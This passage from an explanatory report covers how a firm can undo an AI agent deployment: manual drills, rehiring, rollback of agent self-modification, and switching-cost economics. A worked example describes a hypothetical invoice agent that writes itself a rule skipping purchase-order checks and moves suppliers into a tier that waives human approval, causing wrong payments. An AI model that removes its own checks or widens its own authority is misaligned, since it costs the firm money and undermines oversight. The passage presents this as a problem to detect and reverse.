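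- releasing payments through the bank's own website, with the clerk's own login
- closing the accounts at the end of the month

Approving the agent's suggestions is not a substitute for doing the work, because it is easier for a clerk to judge whether a proposed ledger account looks reasonable than to choose one without a suggestion.

### Running a manual drill

A drill is a planned period in which people do the work without the agent. For the invoice firm, one working day a month might go as follows:

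1. A manager picks the day and sets aside 64 invoices, which is what two clerks can process in eight hours at 15 minutes each. The manager also blocks the agent from paying them.
2. Of the 64, 58 are ordinary invoices that the manager draws at random. The other six are invented, and each contains a known problem, such as a duplicate or a changed bank account.
3. The clerks process all 64 without the agent's suggestions or any other AI tool. This includes chatbots on their own phones, since Italian developers found ways around a national ban.
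4. The manager withdraws the invented invoices before any money leaves the bank and records the results.
5. The clerks add whatever they had to look up or guess to the written procedure.

The agent handles the day's other invoices as usual. The drill takes 16 hours, just under 5% of the clerks' monthly hours. Whether it is worth the money depends on what an outage would cost.

| What to measure | What a poor result suggests | Remedy |
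|---|---|---|
| Minutes per invoice, against 15 before the agent | Lost practice | More frequent drills |
| Share of the invented problems that clerks catch | Lost skill at checking | Training on the problems they missed |
| Invoices that nobody knew how to process | Lost knowledge of exceptions | Asking a former clerk and writing down the answer |
| Time until the first payment goes out | Expired logins or missing rights | Renewing the clerks' access |
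| Invoices the staff could process in a month | Lost capacity | Arrangements for extra staff |

One drill is weak evidence of how well the clerks check invoices. If they miss one problem in five on average, they still have a 26% chance of catching all six invented problems in a drill. A year of monthly drills gives 72 problems, enough for a rough estimate of the share they miss. If the firm has no record of how long an invoice took before the agent arrived, the first drill has to provide the baseline.

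There is little evidence on how often to hold drills. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell within three months, which is a reason to hold at least four a year, though a firm with experienced clerks might need fewer.

Once a year, the firm should also suspend the agent completely for a week that includes a month-end. About 950 invoices would arrive and the clerks could process 320, so they would have to practise choosing the urgent ones. The agent could clear the other 630 afterwards, and few suppliers would notice the delay if the firm normally has 30 days to pay. The week would also test whether the old tools still work. Some Pentagon staff went back to Excel when they lost Claude, which they could not have done if the department had removed Excel too.

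### Rehiring

A drill may show that the clerks are still good at the job but can't process enough invoices. The firm then needs a way to add people quickly, and former clerks are the most useful. If four of them return and need 20 minutes per invoice in their first month, the six clerks can process 3,333 invoices, compared with 2,667 if the four were newcomers.

Former staff may want better terms. SHL, a British company that sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain in 2026. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that, among those whose employers had replaced them with AI and later asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know exactly how AI would affect their role. Only 8% would refuse outright. The survey covered only people with jobs,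 so it excluded those who had retired and might be harder to bring back.

In the same survey, 16% of all respondents said they had been through this. That is hard to reconcile with the US Census Bureau's finding that AI had reduced employment at only 2% of firms. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced. The Associated Press says it is unclear how common such reversals are.

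The invoice firm can prepare before it needs anyone:

1. When clerks leave, it asks them to write down the exceptions they know and whether they would come back for short periods.
2. It agrees a rate in advance with those who are willing, and pays them to take part in one drill a year so that they stay in practice.
3. If it has to rehire, it brings back the person who knows the most exceptions first, to check difficult invoices and train the others.
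4. It promotes one of the two remaining clerks to share the training, as Ford did with some of its specialists.
5. It fills the remaining places with newcomers, who start on simple invoices and take over the harder ones as they learn.

A clerk who left two years ago may have missed a change of accounting software or a new payment rule, so the firm needs to update the list and the written procedure together. It also needs to keep checking who on the list is still available, because they may have found full-time jobs elsewhere. If only one of the four can come back, the firm has three clerks with 500 hours a month between them, enough for about 2,000 invoices at the old pace. It then has to recruit people to process the rest while invoices pile up.

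## Agents that change their own configuration

Many agents can write to the files and stores that shape their own behaviour, so they can change after a firm approves them. Firms that test their agents, drill their clerks and write exit plans usually assume that this will not happen. The invoice firm's agent changed itself in this way when it wrote the note exempting a vendor from purchase-order checks.

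### What an agent can change

The most direct way for an agent to change its own configuration is to edit its instructions. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes Aineko, a running agent that can edit its own character file, which sets out its role and manner. If the software loads such a file into every interaction, an edit can change the agent's behaviour immediately.

Software that writes its own memory is already common. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry information from one task to the next, reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both save information about their users. It cites an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation.

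An agent's skills and tools can change too. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested an agent that writes itself new skills after each round of tasks and uses them in every later round. The study also mentions AHE, a research system that revises an agent's whole harness, the software around the model, which normally includes its tools.

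An agent can widen its permissions without touching the list of permissions. Ding and colleagues describe a defence that cancels a permission when the tool it covers changes, because the old permission would otherwise apply to the new version. If the invoice agent may use the "look up supplier" tool and can also edit that tool's code, it could add a function that updates bank details without changing the list. Ding and colleagues also count the conditions that trigger an agent as part of what it stores. If the invoice agent began to release payments every hour instead of once a day, it would be changing one of those conditions, its own schedule.

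Besides changing itself, an agent with enough access can change the rules in the organisation's own systems. In Digital Transactions' *The SaaS Playbook Built Your Finance Stack. AI Is Breaking It*, Chris Couch of the payments company Flywire describes "Configure" agents, which find bottlenecks in a finance department's approval process and restructure it, or sort vendors into new tiers. Couch writes as a vendor, names no firm that uses such an agent, and says that most finance teams never get that far.

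Suppose a clerk must approve payments above $10,000, and the invoice agent raises that limit to $20,000. The limit is a setting in the accounting software, so it stays at $20,000 even if the firm restores the agent's original instructions or deletes the agent. It also applies to payments that people enter.

### Why restoring the old instructions may not be enough

The firm tested and approved one version of the agent. Once the agent has added a rule and a few dozen notes, the test results and security review apply to a version that is no longer running. Each change may have been reasonable when the agent made it, so there may be no single moment at which it went wrong.

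The changes also interact. For example, the invoice agent might save a note to treat any monthly supplier statement with a reference number as an invoice. This note alone does little harm, because the statement matches no open purchase order and the agent holds it back. Another note allows payment of invoices under $500 without a match, which alone exposes the firm to small losses. With both notes, the agent pays small invoices once when they arrive and again when the statement comes.

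Deleting a bad change may not remove its effects on later ones. Shang and colleagues ran their agent through five rounds of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose until the third round and then fell, ending only 2 points above the first-round rate. Deleting the skills they had identified as harmful recovered only 17% of the loss. Their explanation is that the agent could see its existing skills when it wrote each new one, so a flaw in an early skill passed into later skills that never mention the early one. Existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent was using when it wrote a new one, so it is hard to find the later skills that a flawed one influenced.

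A firm with a copy of the whole library from before the first bad skill could undo this contamination by restoring it, but would lose every good skill written since. Shang and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the contamination irreversible.

Removing a changed rule does not undo the decisions made under it. Payments made under it have already left the bank, and other records may contain its results. Ding and colleagues found that systems that correct a stored fact rarely re-examine the summaries and skills derived from it.

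### The "Layered Mutability" experiments

Hysteresis is behaviour that stays changed after someone has reverted the change that caused it. The word comes from magnetism, and *CrystalMem* (2026) uses it for an agent whose memory allowance shrinks to a quarter and then returns to full size, if the agent's abilities don't return along the same path. Tallam, who works at the software company Kamiwaza AI, measured hysteresis after an edit to an agent's description of itself. The measure is a ratio:

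$$H = \frac{\text{drift left after reverting the edit}}{\text{drift with the edit and memory}}$$

Drift is the distance between the agent's current and original behaviour. A ratio of 0 means that the revert restored the original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 means that it did not reduce the drift.

Tallam ran two experiments, which gave different values. In the smaller one, he gave GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then a second description that made it concise and decisive, with few caveats. The memory came from five messages in which a user asked for fast, confident answers, and the software decided whether to store each message. Tallam then tested the model on five ambiguous work problems, such as an odd-looking payment request just below the amount that triggers a manual check. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how strongly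 it showed the decisive style.

| Condition | Description in force | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Gathered under the edit | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Gathered under the edit | 5.4 |

The edit and memory together raised the score by 5.0 points, from 2.0 to 7.0. After the revert, the description again suggested a careful agent, but the score was still 3.4 points above the control, so about two-thirds of the shift (3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68) remained.

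The figure is easy to over-interpret because the reverted agent was partly following stored messages that asked for speed. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have stored the same messages and behaved the same way, but the experiment did not include such an agent. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment used a single model family and a small set of hand-written tasks, and calls the result preliminary.

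The larger experiment, a pilot from April 2026, dropped the judge and used two models from different suppliers, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept the four conditions and asked each model ten questions about operational security, such as when to disclose a breach, three times per condition, for 240 answers. The memory was a fixed list of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the test questions. A program compared each answer with the control's answer to the same question by the share of characters that would have to change and by the distance between the two texts' embeddings, a rough measure of difference in meaning.

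| Model | Measure | Edit only | Edit and memory | Reverted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Characters | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.759 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | Meaning | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Characters | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Meaning | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.80 |

Dividing the averages for GPT-4o mini's meaning score gives 0.149 / 0.196 = 0.76. The reported value is 0.78 because Tallam calculated a ratio for each of the 30 answers and then averaged the ratios. All four values are far above the 0.30 threshold Tallam set two days before the run.

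Even so, the pilot provides little evidence about hysteresis. Tallam's main caveat is that no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory, so the drift might come from any change to the text the model reads before a question. A stronger objection is that the 50 items were the same whichever description was used, so the reverted agent held nothing that the edit had produced. It differed from the control only in having 50 extra items to read, so the ratio seems to measure mainly the effect of those items.

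Answer length is another confound that Tallam raises. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition, 508 with the edit, 318 with the edit and memory, and 575 after the revert. The 50 brief answers in memory may have led the model to write shorter answers, and a short text differs from a long one in most of its characters even when both mean the same thing. Tallam therefore gives more weight to the meaning scores. Both models were also small and cheap. The program that reported the result used a looser rule than the written plan, although the results met both. Tallam has planned a study of 2,700 answers that adds a cleared memory and neutral filler text of matching length.

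The experiments show why a restored instruction file is poor evidence of restored behaviour. They also point to a complete remedy for agents like these. A rented model's weights don't change as the agent works, so a change can persist only in the agent's instructions, memory and other stored parts, or in the records it reads from the firm's systems. If the supplier still runs the same model, the firm can get the approved agent back by restoring all of these together, but it loses everything useful the agent has stored since approval.

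### How few systems offer a way back

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent agents by what they cover. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offer any form of rollback. None of the works from before 2025 did, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. These counts reflect the researchers' own classification. Because the survey covers research papers, they also don't show how many commercial products can undo changes.

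The 27 include three different kinds of rollback:

- Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored. The invoice firm would use it to remove a bad note.
- Workflow rollback compensates for a job that stopped partway, as SagaLLM does when it cancels the earlier bookings of a failed trip.
- External-effect rollback undoes something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment.

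Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high a count for external effects, the kind that matters most to a firm whose agent pays suppliers. They also found no work reporting how often recovery succeeds after stored information is corrupted, or what recovery costs.

Commercial products offer some control over memory. In ChatGPT, users can view, change and delete saved memories or switch the feature off, but deleting a memory doesn't delete the chats, files or connected apps that may hold the same fact. Users can ask Copilot what it remembers, and in Claude Code they can edit the memory files directly. According to Ding and colleagues, the public controls rarely show which memories came from other memories, or which outside actions a memory influenced. A clerk could therefore delete a bad note and still have no list of the payments made because of it.

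### Keeping versions and a baseline

The firm can supply much of what these products lack by saving numbered versions of its agent. Each version is a complete copy of the configuration with the exact name of the model, and should also include any settings in the firm's own systems that the agent can change, such as approval limits. The firm saves a version when it approves the agent and another every night, in a place where the agent's account can't write. If the log records the version number beside each action, the firm can find every payment made under a given rule with one search.

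The approved version is worth keeping even when the agent's changes look like improvements. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models skills written by experts and asked the models to find problems in the text and improve it, thirty times in a row. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the average success rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as without any skill.

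The models tended to discard what only the expert knew. Guo and colleagues asked each model to write its own versions of a skill from the topic alone, and checked which of the expert's points appeared in them. After thirty rewrites of the expert's skill, 84.2% of the points that appeared in all of the model's own versions had survived, but only 23.1% of the points that appeared in none. Restoring the lost points that the model never wrote itself recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench. At the invoice firm, such points would include which supplier sends statements that look like invoices. The models had no feedback between rewrites, so an agent whose clerks correct it might do better.

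A saved version shows what changed in the text. To see what changed in the agent's behaviour, the firm can compare it with a baseline, which is a record of how the agent behaved in its approved configuration. The firm can create this by running the approved agent several times on the 1,000 past invoices it collected for comparing models, and recording the average result and the normal variation. Later tests should use a copy of the agent that can't pay anyone or save new notes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses a similar method, copying an agent's stored memories or skills at each checkpoint and testing the copy on tasks it hasn't seen.

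Each comparison should be with the approved version, not the previous week's. Suppose the approved agent holds back 48 of 50 test invoices that have no purchase order, and each week's new notes lower that number by one. Comparing each week with the last shows a drop of one, which looks like chance. After ten weeks the agent holds back only 38, a decline that comparisons with the approved version would have revealed much earlier.

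Memory needs the closest watch. Tallam offers a rough score for how hard a part of an agent is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\text{rate of change} \times \text{effect on other parts} \times (1 - \text{ease of reversal})}{\text{visibility} + 0.05}$$

Tallam's illustrative values give 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 0.02 for a self-description and 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61 for memory. The inputs are guesses, so the exact scores mean little, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Anyone can read and revert a one-page description, while the effect of several hundred notes is hard to see by reading them.

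### Recovering from a rule the agent wrote itself

Suppose the invoice firm's clerks have sometimes approved invoices without purchase orders from familiar suppliers, and the agent has saved a note each time. At the start of June, it turns the notes into a rule in its instruction file to skip the purchase-order check for any supplier the firm has paid at least three times. It then writes a skill for fast processing that repeats the rule in different words. It also moves 300 suppliers into a "trusted" tier in the accounting software, which waives a clerk's approval for payments above $10,000. On the last day of June, the warehouse tells a clerk that the firm has paid for goods it never ordered.

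1. Freeze the agent. An administrator removes its payment rights and stops it from writing to its instructions, skills and memory. This includes any overnight job that merges notes, which could otherwise copy the rule somewhere new during the investigation. The administrator then saves the agent as it stands, as evidence. The agent can still draft entries for the clerks to check and pay.
2. Compare the configuration with the approved version. This turns up the rule, the skill and 60 new notes. The accounting software's own change log shows the 300 suppliers, which a comparison of the agent's files alone would have missed.
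3. Revert the changes. The administrator restores the instruction file, removes the skill and returns the suppliers to their old tiers, leaving alone any supplier whose tier a member of staff has since changed on purpose.
4. Test against the baseline. The firm runs a copy of the agent on the 50 test invoices without purchase orders.
5. Isolate memories by origin. The clerk sorts the 60 notes by what produced them. In this example, 12 came from clerks' direct instructions and 33 describe invoice layouts. The other 15 record that the firm paid an unmatched invoice and nobody complained. The clerk moves those 15 to a store that the agent can't read, rebuilds any summaries and search indexes that drew on them, and repeats the test.
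6. Trace the affected decisions. The clerk lists every payment made while the rule was in force.

The invented test results below show why the fifth step matters.

| Configuration tested | Invoices held back, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Approved version | 48 |
| With the rule, the skill and all 60 notes | 5 |
| After reverting the rule and the skill | 20 |
| After also isolating the 15 notes | 47 |

The agent's changes lowered the result by 43. After the revert it was still 28 below the baseline, a hysteresis ratio of 28 / 43 = 0.65. Isolating the notes raised the result to 47, which is 1 below the baseline. If the approved version's runs had varied between 46 and 49, 47 would be a normal result and the firm could stop there. If the result had risen only to 30, some other note or setting would still be affecting the agent.

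This sorting works only if each note has its date and source. Without them, the clerk can restore the memory saved with the approved version, which predates all 60 notes. That also removes the 45 harmless ones, so someone has to re-enter anything useful from them. Deleting every note that no person wrote would be a mistake, because in the audit that Ding and colleagues cite, it would have removed nearly everything.

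The tracing takes the longest. If 60% of invoices come from repeat suppliers, the agent skipped the check on 2,400 invoices worth $3.6 million in June. Checking them by hand at 15 minutes each would take 600 hours, nearly two months of both clerks' time. An ordinary program can compare them with the purchase orders overnight. Suppose it finds 120 without a match. The clerks review these in 30 hours and find 12 payments the firm didn't owe, totalling $18,000. The firm can pursue those 12 as it would any wrong payment, though only about three are likely to be recent enough for a bank reversal.

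The clerks should also check the large payments to "trusted" suppliers that went out without approval, and ask whether colleagues have adapted to the rule. Purchasing staff may have stopped raising orders for familiar suppliers because the invoices got paid anyway. If so, the restored agent will hold back legitimate invoices until staff start raising those orders again.

### Preventing the problem, and what prevention costs

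The June rule made the agent process invoices faster, so it would have looked like a success to anyone measuring speed. Of the 2,400 invoices the agent didn't check, 2,280 would have passed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* says more generally that local success shows that a change is useful, not that the agent has permission to apply it more widely. A firm can control the wider use of such changes in several ways, and can combine them.

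| Choice | How it works | Cost in usefulness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | The agent's account can't write to any part of its configuration | The agent repeats mistakes until a person updates it | Changes in suppliers or in the model |
| Reviewed changes | The agent proposes changes, and a person or a test accepts them | Some useful changes wait or fail | Changes that are harmful only together |
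| Fresh authorisation | Payment rights lapse whenever the configuration changes | Clerks release payments until someone approves the new version | Faults that the approval tests don't cover |

A fixed configuration is the simplest to reverse because the agent has made no changes to undo. Going by Guo and colleagues' results, a firm may lose little by stopping an agent from rewriting instructions that the firm's experts wrote. It loses more by stopping the agent from saving any notes. If a supplier changes its invoice layout, an agent that can't save a note may misread the new layout every time until a clerk edits the instructions.

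Shang and colleagues provide the best evidence for reviewing changes before they take effect. In their system, a new skill stays hidden from the agent until it passes three checks. A program checks its format, the agent attempts a separate set of tasks with and without it, and a language model looks for invented facts and contradictions. Skills that pass must then improve results in combination with the others, which catches skills that are harmless alone but harmful together. The agent with these checks improved in every round and finished 10 percentage points above the best round of the agent without them, with about a fifth as many skills. It did slightly worse early on because the checks also rejected some harmless skills. The final evaluation had only 25 tasks, so the 10-point difference amounts to two or three tasks.

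Automatic checks catch only the problems that the test tasks expose. A rule to skip purchase-order checks would pass a test in which every invoice has a valid purchase order. A clerk who reads the proposed changes could spot the rule, and reading 60 notes a month at five minutes each would take five hours. However, a clerk who reads the notes one at a time will probably miss conflicts between them.

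Fresh authorisation ties an agent's right to make payments to a particular version of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that systems should decide an agent's authority at each tool call instead of granting it broadly in advance. The invoice firm could have its payment software refuse any request from a version that nobody has approved. If every saved note counted as a new version, the agent would hardly ever be allowed to pay anyone. If the firm instead approves changes together once a month, and testing takes two of the month's 21 working days, the clerks have to release about 380 payments themselves, which takes a little over six hours.

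*EvoUndo* (2026) limits an agent to changes it can recover from and has the model write the recovery program. The paper reports reliable recovery when the recovery language suits the kind of state that changed, but the experiments ran in isolated test environments.

The invoice firm could vary its controls by letting the agent save notes about invoice layouts freely, requiring a clerk's approval for anything that removes a check, and preventing the agent's account from changing payment limits and supplier tiers. The 15 notes behind the June rule are harder to control, because each one correctly recorded that the firm had paid a particular invoice without a purchase order, and a clerk would have had little reason to reject any of them.

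## Estimating the cost of reversal before committing

Restricting what an agent may change about itself takes the invoice firm's clerks a few hours a month. Drills, exit plans and a second supplier are further expenses, and the firm can't tell which are worth paying for until it has estimated what a reversal would cost. It should make the estimate before any clerks leave, while it can still choose to keep them.

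### The invoice firm's reversal bill

The figures in this example are invented. The four clerks who left each cost $5,000 a month, so the firm saves $20,000 a month in wages. The agent costs $6,000 a month, leaving a net saving of $14,000 a month. The following costs of a full reversal would count against that saving.

| Item | How the firm gets the figure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up of wrong payments, access and records | A lump sum | $15,000 |
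| Rehiring and training four clerks | $8,000 each | $32,000 |
| Temporary cover while it recruits | Three months at $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Total | | $137,000 |

Temporary cover is the largest item. The two remaining clerks can't process 2,667 of the monthly invoices. If temporary staff take 30 minutes on each, they need 1,333 hours a month, which costs $46,700 at $35 an hour. Supervising them adds $3,300. The firm saves $20,000 because it isn't yet paying the four clerks it is trying to hire, so the net cost of the cover is $30,000 a month.

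The total equals 9.8 months of savings. A firm that reverses sooner loses money compared with keeping its six clerks. One that reverses after exactly a year is $31,000 ahead, before the cost of setting up the agent.

### What a supplier can charge a customer who can't easily leave

The $6,000 fee may increase, because a supplier can charge more once leaving has become expensive. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys economists' work on how switching costs affect prices.

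Their simplest model has two identical sellers, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs a seller $c_1$ in the first period and $c_2$ in the second, and changing sellers costs the customer $s$. The sellers can't commit to later prices. In the second period, the rival can't profitably charge less than $c_2$, so the present seller keeps the customer by charging just under $c_2 + s$. Both sellers know in advance that winning the customer will bring in an extra $s$ later, and competition makes them give that amount away at the start:

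$$p_1 = c_1 - s, \qquad p_2 = c_2 + s, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = c_1 + c_2$$

The customer gets a bargain, then pays too much, and over both periods pays exactly what it would have paid without a switching cost.

Suppose it costs any supplier $6,000 a month to provide the invoice agent, and moving to a rival's agent would cost the firm $24,000. If prices are set a year at a time, the firm pays $4,000 a month in the first year and $8,000 in the second. Reversal would cost the equivalent of 8.6 months of savings at the introductory price, but 11.4 months at the second-year price, which the firm will be paying when it is most likely to want to leave.

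A supplier can charge only as much as the firm's next-best alternative would cost. While a rival's agent is available for $6,000 plus the cost of moving, the present supplier can't charge much above $8,000. If every agent became more expensive at once, the firm's only alternative would be clerks. Before letting its clerks go, the firm would have paid no more for an agent than their wages of $20,000 a month. Afterwards, with the $137,000 cost of reversal spread over a year, it would pay up to about $31,400 a month before going back to clerks became cheaper.

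Farrell and Klemperer warn that the simplest model is misleading, because the early discount often doesn't fully make up for the later overcharge. On balance, they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. A low first price also encourages customers to buy too much early on, as the invoice firm would if it used the cheap year to let its suppliers bill weekly. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) shows that sellers in such a market may compete hard for customers at first but end up charging the same prices as sellers who collude.

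Foreseeing the later price does not always help the customer. It makes no difference in the two-seller model above, because competition gives the customer a low opening price either way. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, finds that foresight can even weaken early competition when the sellers' products differ. Customers know that a seller with a large share will charge more later, so a low opening price attracts fewer of them.

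These theories are older than AI agents, and they don't show that AI suppliers price this way. Farrell and Klemperer cite some evidence from earlier computer purchases, a study of US federal agencies buying mainframes in the 1970s. It found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after allowing for other reasons to choose it. The invoice firm can protect itself by agreeing the second-year price before it signs, though it should then expect a smaller introductory discount.

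### The value of deciding later

The firm could also keep the four clerks for a while after the agent starts. Economists studying land first worked out what such a delay is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions that nobody can take back, such as developing a piece of wild land whose future value is uncertain. As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model, the owner chooses in each of two periods whether to develop or preserve. Land developed in the first period stays developed, and by the start of the second the owner has learned what each choice is worth. The option value is

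$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1])$$

where $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and $E$ means the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after the uncertainty has gone. The second is the result of choosing now, on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because an owner who knows more can always make the same choice as before.

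For the invoice firm, "developing" means letting the clerks go. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent works well and saves $168,000 over the next year, and a 20% chance that the firm has to remove it.

| | Agent works (80%) | Agent fails (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerks have already left | $168,000 | –$137,000 | $107,000 |
| The firm decides after a trial | $168,000 | –$15,000 | $131,400 |

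If the clerks are still there when the agent fails, the firm pays only for the clean-up, so the option of keeping them is worth $24,400. Each month of trial costs $20,000 in wages the firm could have saved. A one-month trial is therefore worth it, but a three-month trial, at $60,000, is not unless the chance of failure is above 49%.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something from the delay. If a month's trial would expose only half of the bad agents, the option is worth $12,200, which is less than the $20,000 cost of waiting a month. If nobody checks the agent's payments during that month, the firm learns nothing and the delay still costs $20,000.

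A firm that starts its agent in January would pay $240,000 in wages to keep its clerks until the agent has been through a year-end. Starting in November would cut that to $40,000, and finding the clerks other useful work in the meantime would cut it further.

Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, write that a firm demands more from an investment than a positive expected return when future profits are uncertain, it can't recover all its costs if it changes its mind, and it can delay. They add that an investment the firm can partly undo includes an option to pull out, which should make the firm more willing to invest. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, reach the same result, and add that the chance to expand later reduces the incentive to invest now. Most firms have both options to some degree,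 so the net effect can go either way.

The firm can therefore prepare for a reversal instead of waiting. If it could cut temporary cover from three months to one, a reversal would cost $77,000 instead of $137,000. The option to decide later would then be worth only $12,400, and the firm should let the clerks go without even a one-month trial.

Dixit and Pindyck also observe that a steel company wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed and nobody will pay much for it. Firms could face a similar problem when hiring temporary clerks. If a supplier withdrew a popular model overnight, many firms would be looking for the same clerks in the same week, and $35 an hour would be too low an estimate.

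### When a yearly drill pays for itself

Suppose the firm's programme of manual drills costs $12,000 a year. About $5,800 of this is the two clerks' time, and the rest covers everyone else involved and the annual week without the agent. If a reversal happens, the drills mean the firm needs one month of temporary cover instead of three, which saves $60,000.

A precaution pays for itself when the yearly chance of needing it, $q$, satisfies

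$$q > \frac{\text{yearly cost of the precaution}}{\text{amount it saves in a reversal}} = \frac{12{,}000}{60{,}000} = 20\%$$

The result depends heavily on how quickly the temporary staff work.

| Minutes per invoice for temporary staff | Extra cost of cover per month | Saved by two months' less cover | Yearly chance above which the drills pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 20% |
| 20 | $14,400 | $28,900 | 42% |
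| 15 | $6,700 | $13,300 | 90% |

If outsiders can work at a clerk's normal pace, the firm hardly needs drills, and the whole reversal costs $67,000, or 4.8 months of savings. Drills are most useful where the work has many exceptions that an outsider wouldn't know. A manager can test an outsider's pace cheaply by timing a temporary clerk on 50 past invoices.

The yearly chance of reversal is the hardest input to find. Sinch's 74% isn't a substitute because it includes brief withdrawals. Each firm has to make its own guess from the reasons it might have to stop, such as a supplier's record of retiring models or a regulator's doubts about agents making payments. The two months of cover that drills are assumed to save is also a guess, since nobody has measured it.

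### What the sum leaves out

The clean-up figure assumes the firm finds errors quickly. The rule the agent wrote for itself in June led to $18,000 of payments the firm didn't owe, more than the $15,000 allowed for the whole clean-up. If the rule had run for a year at the same rate, the wrong payments would have reached $216,000. If the suppliers returned half of that, the firm would still lose $108,000.

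A price rise gives the firm a reason to leave but also shrinks the savings that would pay for leaving. If the fee goes from $6,000 to $10,000 a month, the same reversal costs 13.7 months of savings instead of 9.8.

After two years of 20% annual growth in invoices, the firm needs nine clerks, so it has to hire seven, not four. With the same assumptions about pace and pay, the bill rises to about $208,000. The agent is also replacing more clerks by then, so if its fee hasn't grown with the volume, the bill equals only 7.2 months of savings. But the firm still has to find the cash, and its monthly payroll afterwards is $45,000, up from $30,000 before it had the agent. It could reduce the number of invoices by asking suppliers to bill monthly again.

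### The case against paying for reversibility

The firm pays for precautions every year, even though it may never need to reverse the deployment. If the chance of a reversal is 5% a year, the firm spends $12,000 a year on drills to avoid an expected annual loss of $3,000. Delaying the agent to perfect the exit plan costs more, at $14,000 a month in lost savings, so a three-month delay costs as much as three and a half years of drills.

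Keeping a third clerk as spare capacity would cost $60,000 a year, more than a third of the net saving, and would reduce the cost of a reversal by only $28,000. The clerk would not be worth the cost as insurance against reversal alone, even if the firm were certain to reverse every year, but may still be worth having to check the agent's work.

Farrell and Klemperer's model provides another reason not to pay for the ability to leave. If suppliers compete hard for new customers, the introductory discount has already compensated the firm for being locked in, and money spent on being able to leave offsets part of that discount. The argument is weaker where one supplier dominates, because that supplier has less need to offer a discount.

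A more common argument is that better and cheaper models will lower switching costs by themselves. A more capable model may need less careful instructions, and it can help rewrite prompts and run the tests. Customers on OpenRouter already change models often. A lower price also helps. If the fee fell to $3,000 a month, savings would cover the cost of the reversal in 8.1 months.

This is a reasonable argument for spending less on preparing to change models, but a weak one for spending less on preparing to return to manual work. Rehiring and temporary cover make up $122,000 of the $137,000. A better model won't reduce either cost and will probably raise both, because fewer people will keep practising the work and the volume will grow. A better model makes the firm less likely to want to remove the agent for poor results, but a government order or a supplier's withdrawal could still force it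 to, however good the model is.

Sellers may not let switching costs fall. Farrell and Klemperer argue that incompatible products are often more profitable than compatible ones, especially for dominant firms, so firms probably seek incompatibility too often. An example would be storing an agent's memory in a format that only one supplier can read.

The cheapest precautions are worth taking even if a firm thinks a reversal is unlikely. Asking each of the four departing clerks to spend a day writing down the exceptions they know has a one-time cost of about $960. If the notes shorten the temporary cover after a reversal by one week, they save about $7,000, so they are worth the cost if the chance of ever reversing is above 14%. At a 5% chance of reversal each year, the cumulative chance passes 14% in about three years.
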